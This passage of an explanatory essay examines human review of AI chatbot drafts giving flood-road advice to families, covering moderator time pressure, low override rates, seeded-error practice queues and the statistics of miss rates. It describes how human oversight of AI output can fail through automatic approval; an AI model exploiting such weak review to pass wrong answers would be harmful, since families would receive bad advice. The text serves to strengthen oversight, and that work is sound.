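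This calculation doesn't settle who should accept the risk, because the agency saves money while the family bears most of the harm. An average can also hide a group that gets much worse advice, such as Pashto speakers. McElhinney and colleagues recommend giving affected communities the authority to make an agency pause or stop a system. That would be better than only asking for feedback, but a community also needs to know what would replace the system, because people can't freely reject a chatbot if the agency has already closed the telephone line.

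### Human review when reviewers have too little time

Human review seems to resolve much of this dispute only if the reviewer has enough time and current information to stop a bad answer. At 17 drafts an hour, the rate implied by Signpost's productivity figure in the earlier example, a moderator has about three and a half minutes for each. If confirming a road by telephone takes six minutes, the moderator can't do it for every draft. Most of the review would be checking the wording against an article that may be out of date.

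McElhinney and colleagues call for agencies to check regularly whether staff can override the AI in practice, including through interviews and a record of how often they do. If staff aren't overriding it, the agency has to find out why and address causes such as time pressure.

If moderators override only 2% of drafts, the AI may be very good or the moderators may be approving almost everything, including errors. To find out which, an agency can mix drafts with known errors into a practice queue and count how many the moderators catch. The test should include answers that match an old article but are no longer true, and drafts should arrive as fast as they would in a flood.

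Such a test needs a fair number of errors. If moderators miss a share *m* of errors and catch each one independently, the chance that they catch all *n* is

$$(1-m)^n.$$

If a team catches all 20 errors in a test, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is still 14%. It would have to catch about 60 without a miss to bring that limit below 5%. A manager who tries five bad answers and sees the team catch them all has learned very little about how many it would miss during an emergency.

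McElhinney and colleagues also suggest making approval slightly harder, for example by having reviewers write a short reason for accepting or rejecting each answer. This could interrupt automatic approval, but if each note takes 30 seconds, writing 17 an hour would take eight and a half minutes. Tired staff may also paste the same reason each time, so the agency would need to test whether the notes help them catch more errors.

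They also suggest showing reviewers the model's confidence. For road conditions, the age of the information would probably be more useful. A draft about the river road could open with the time of the last check and the phone number of whoever made it. The software could block approval once the check had expired.

McElhinney and colleagues cite an estimate of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough outside assessment of an AI system, which most agencies can't afford on their own. A practice queue costs much less, and an agency can run one before every flood season. If its moderators miss too many errors at the expected speed, the agency should limit the chatbot to a narrower range of questions and send the rest straight to the fallback. If it told the moderators to work faster instead, a person would still approve every answer, but more wrong answers would reach families.
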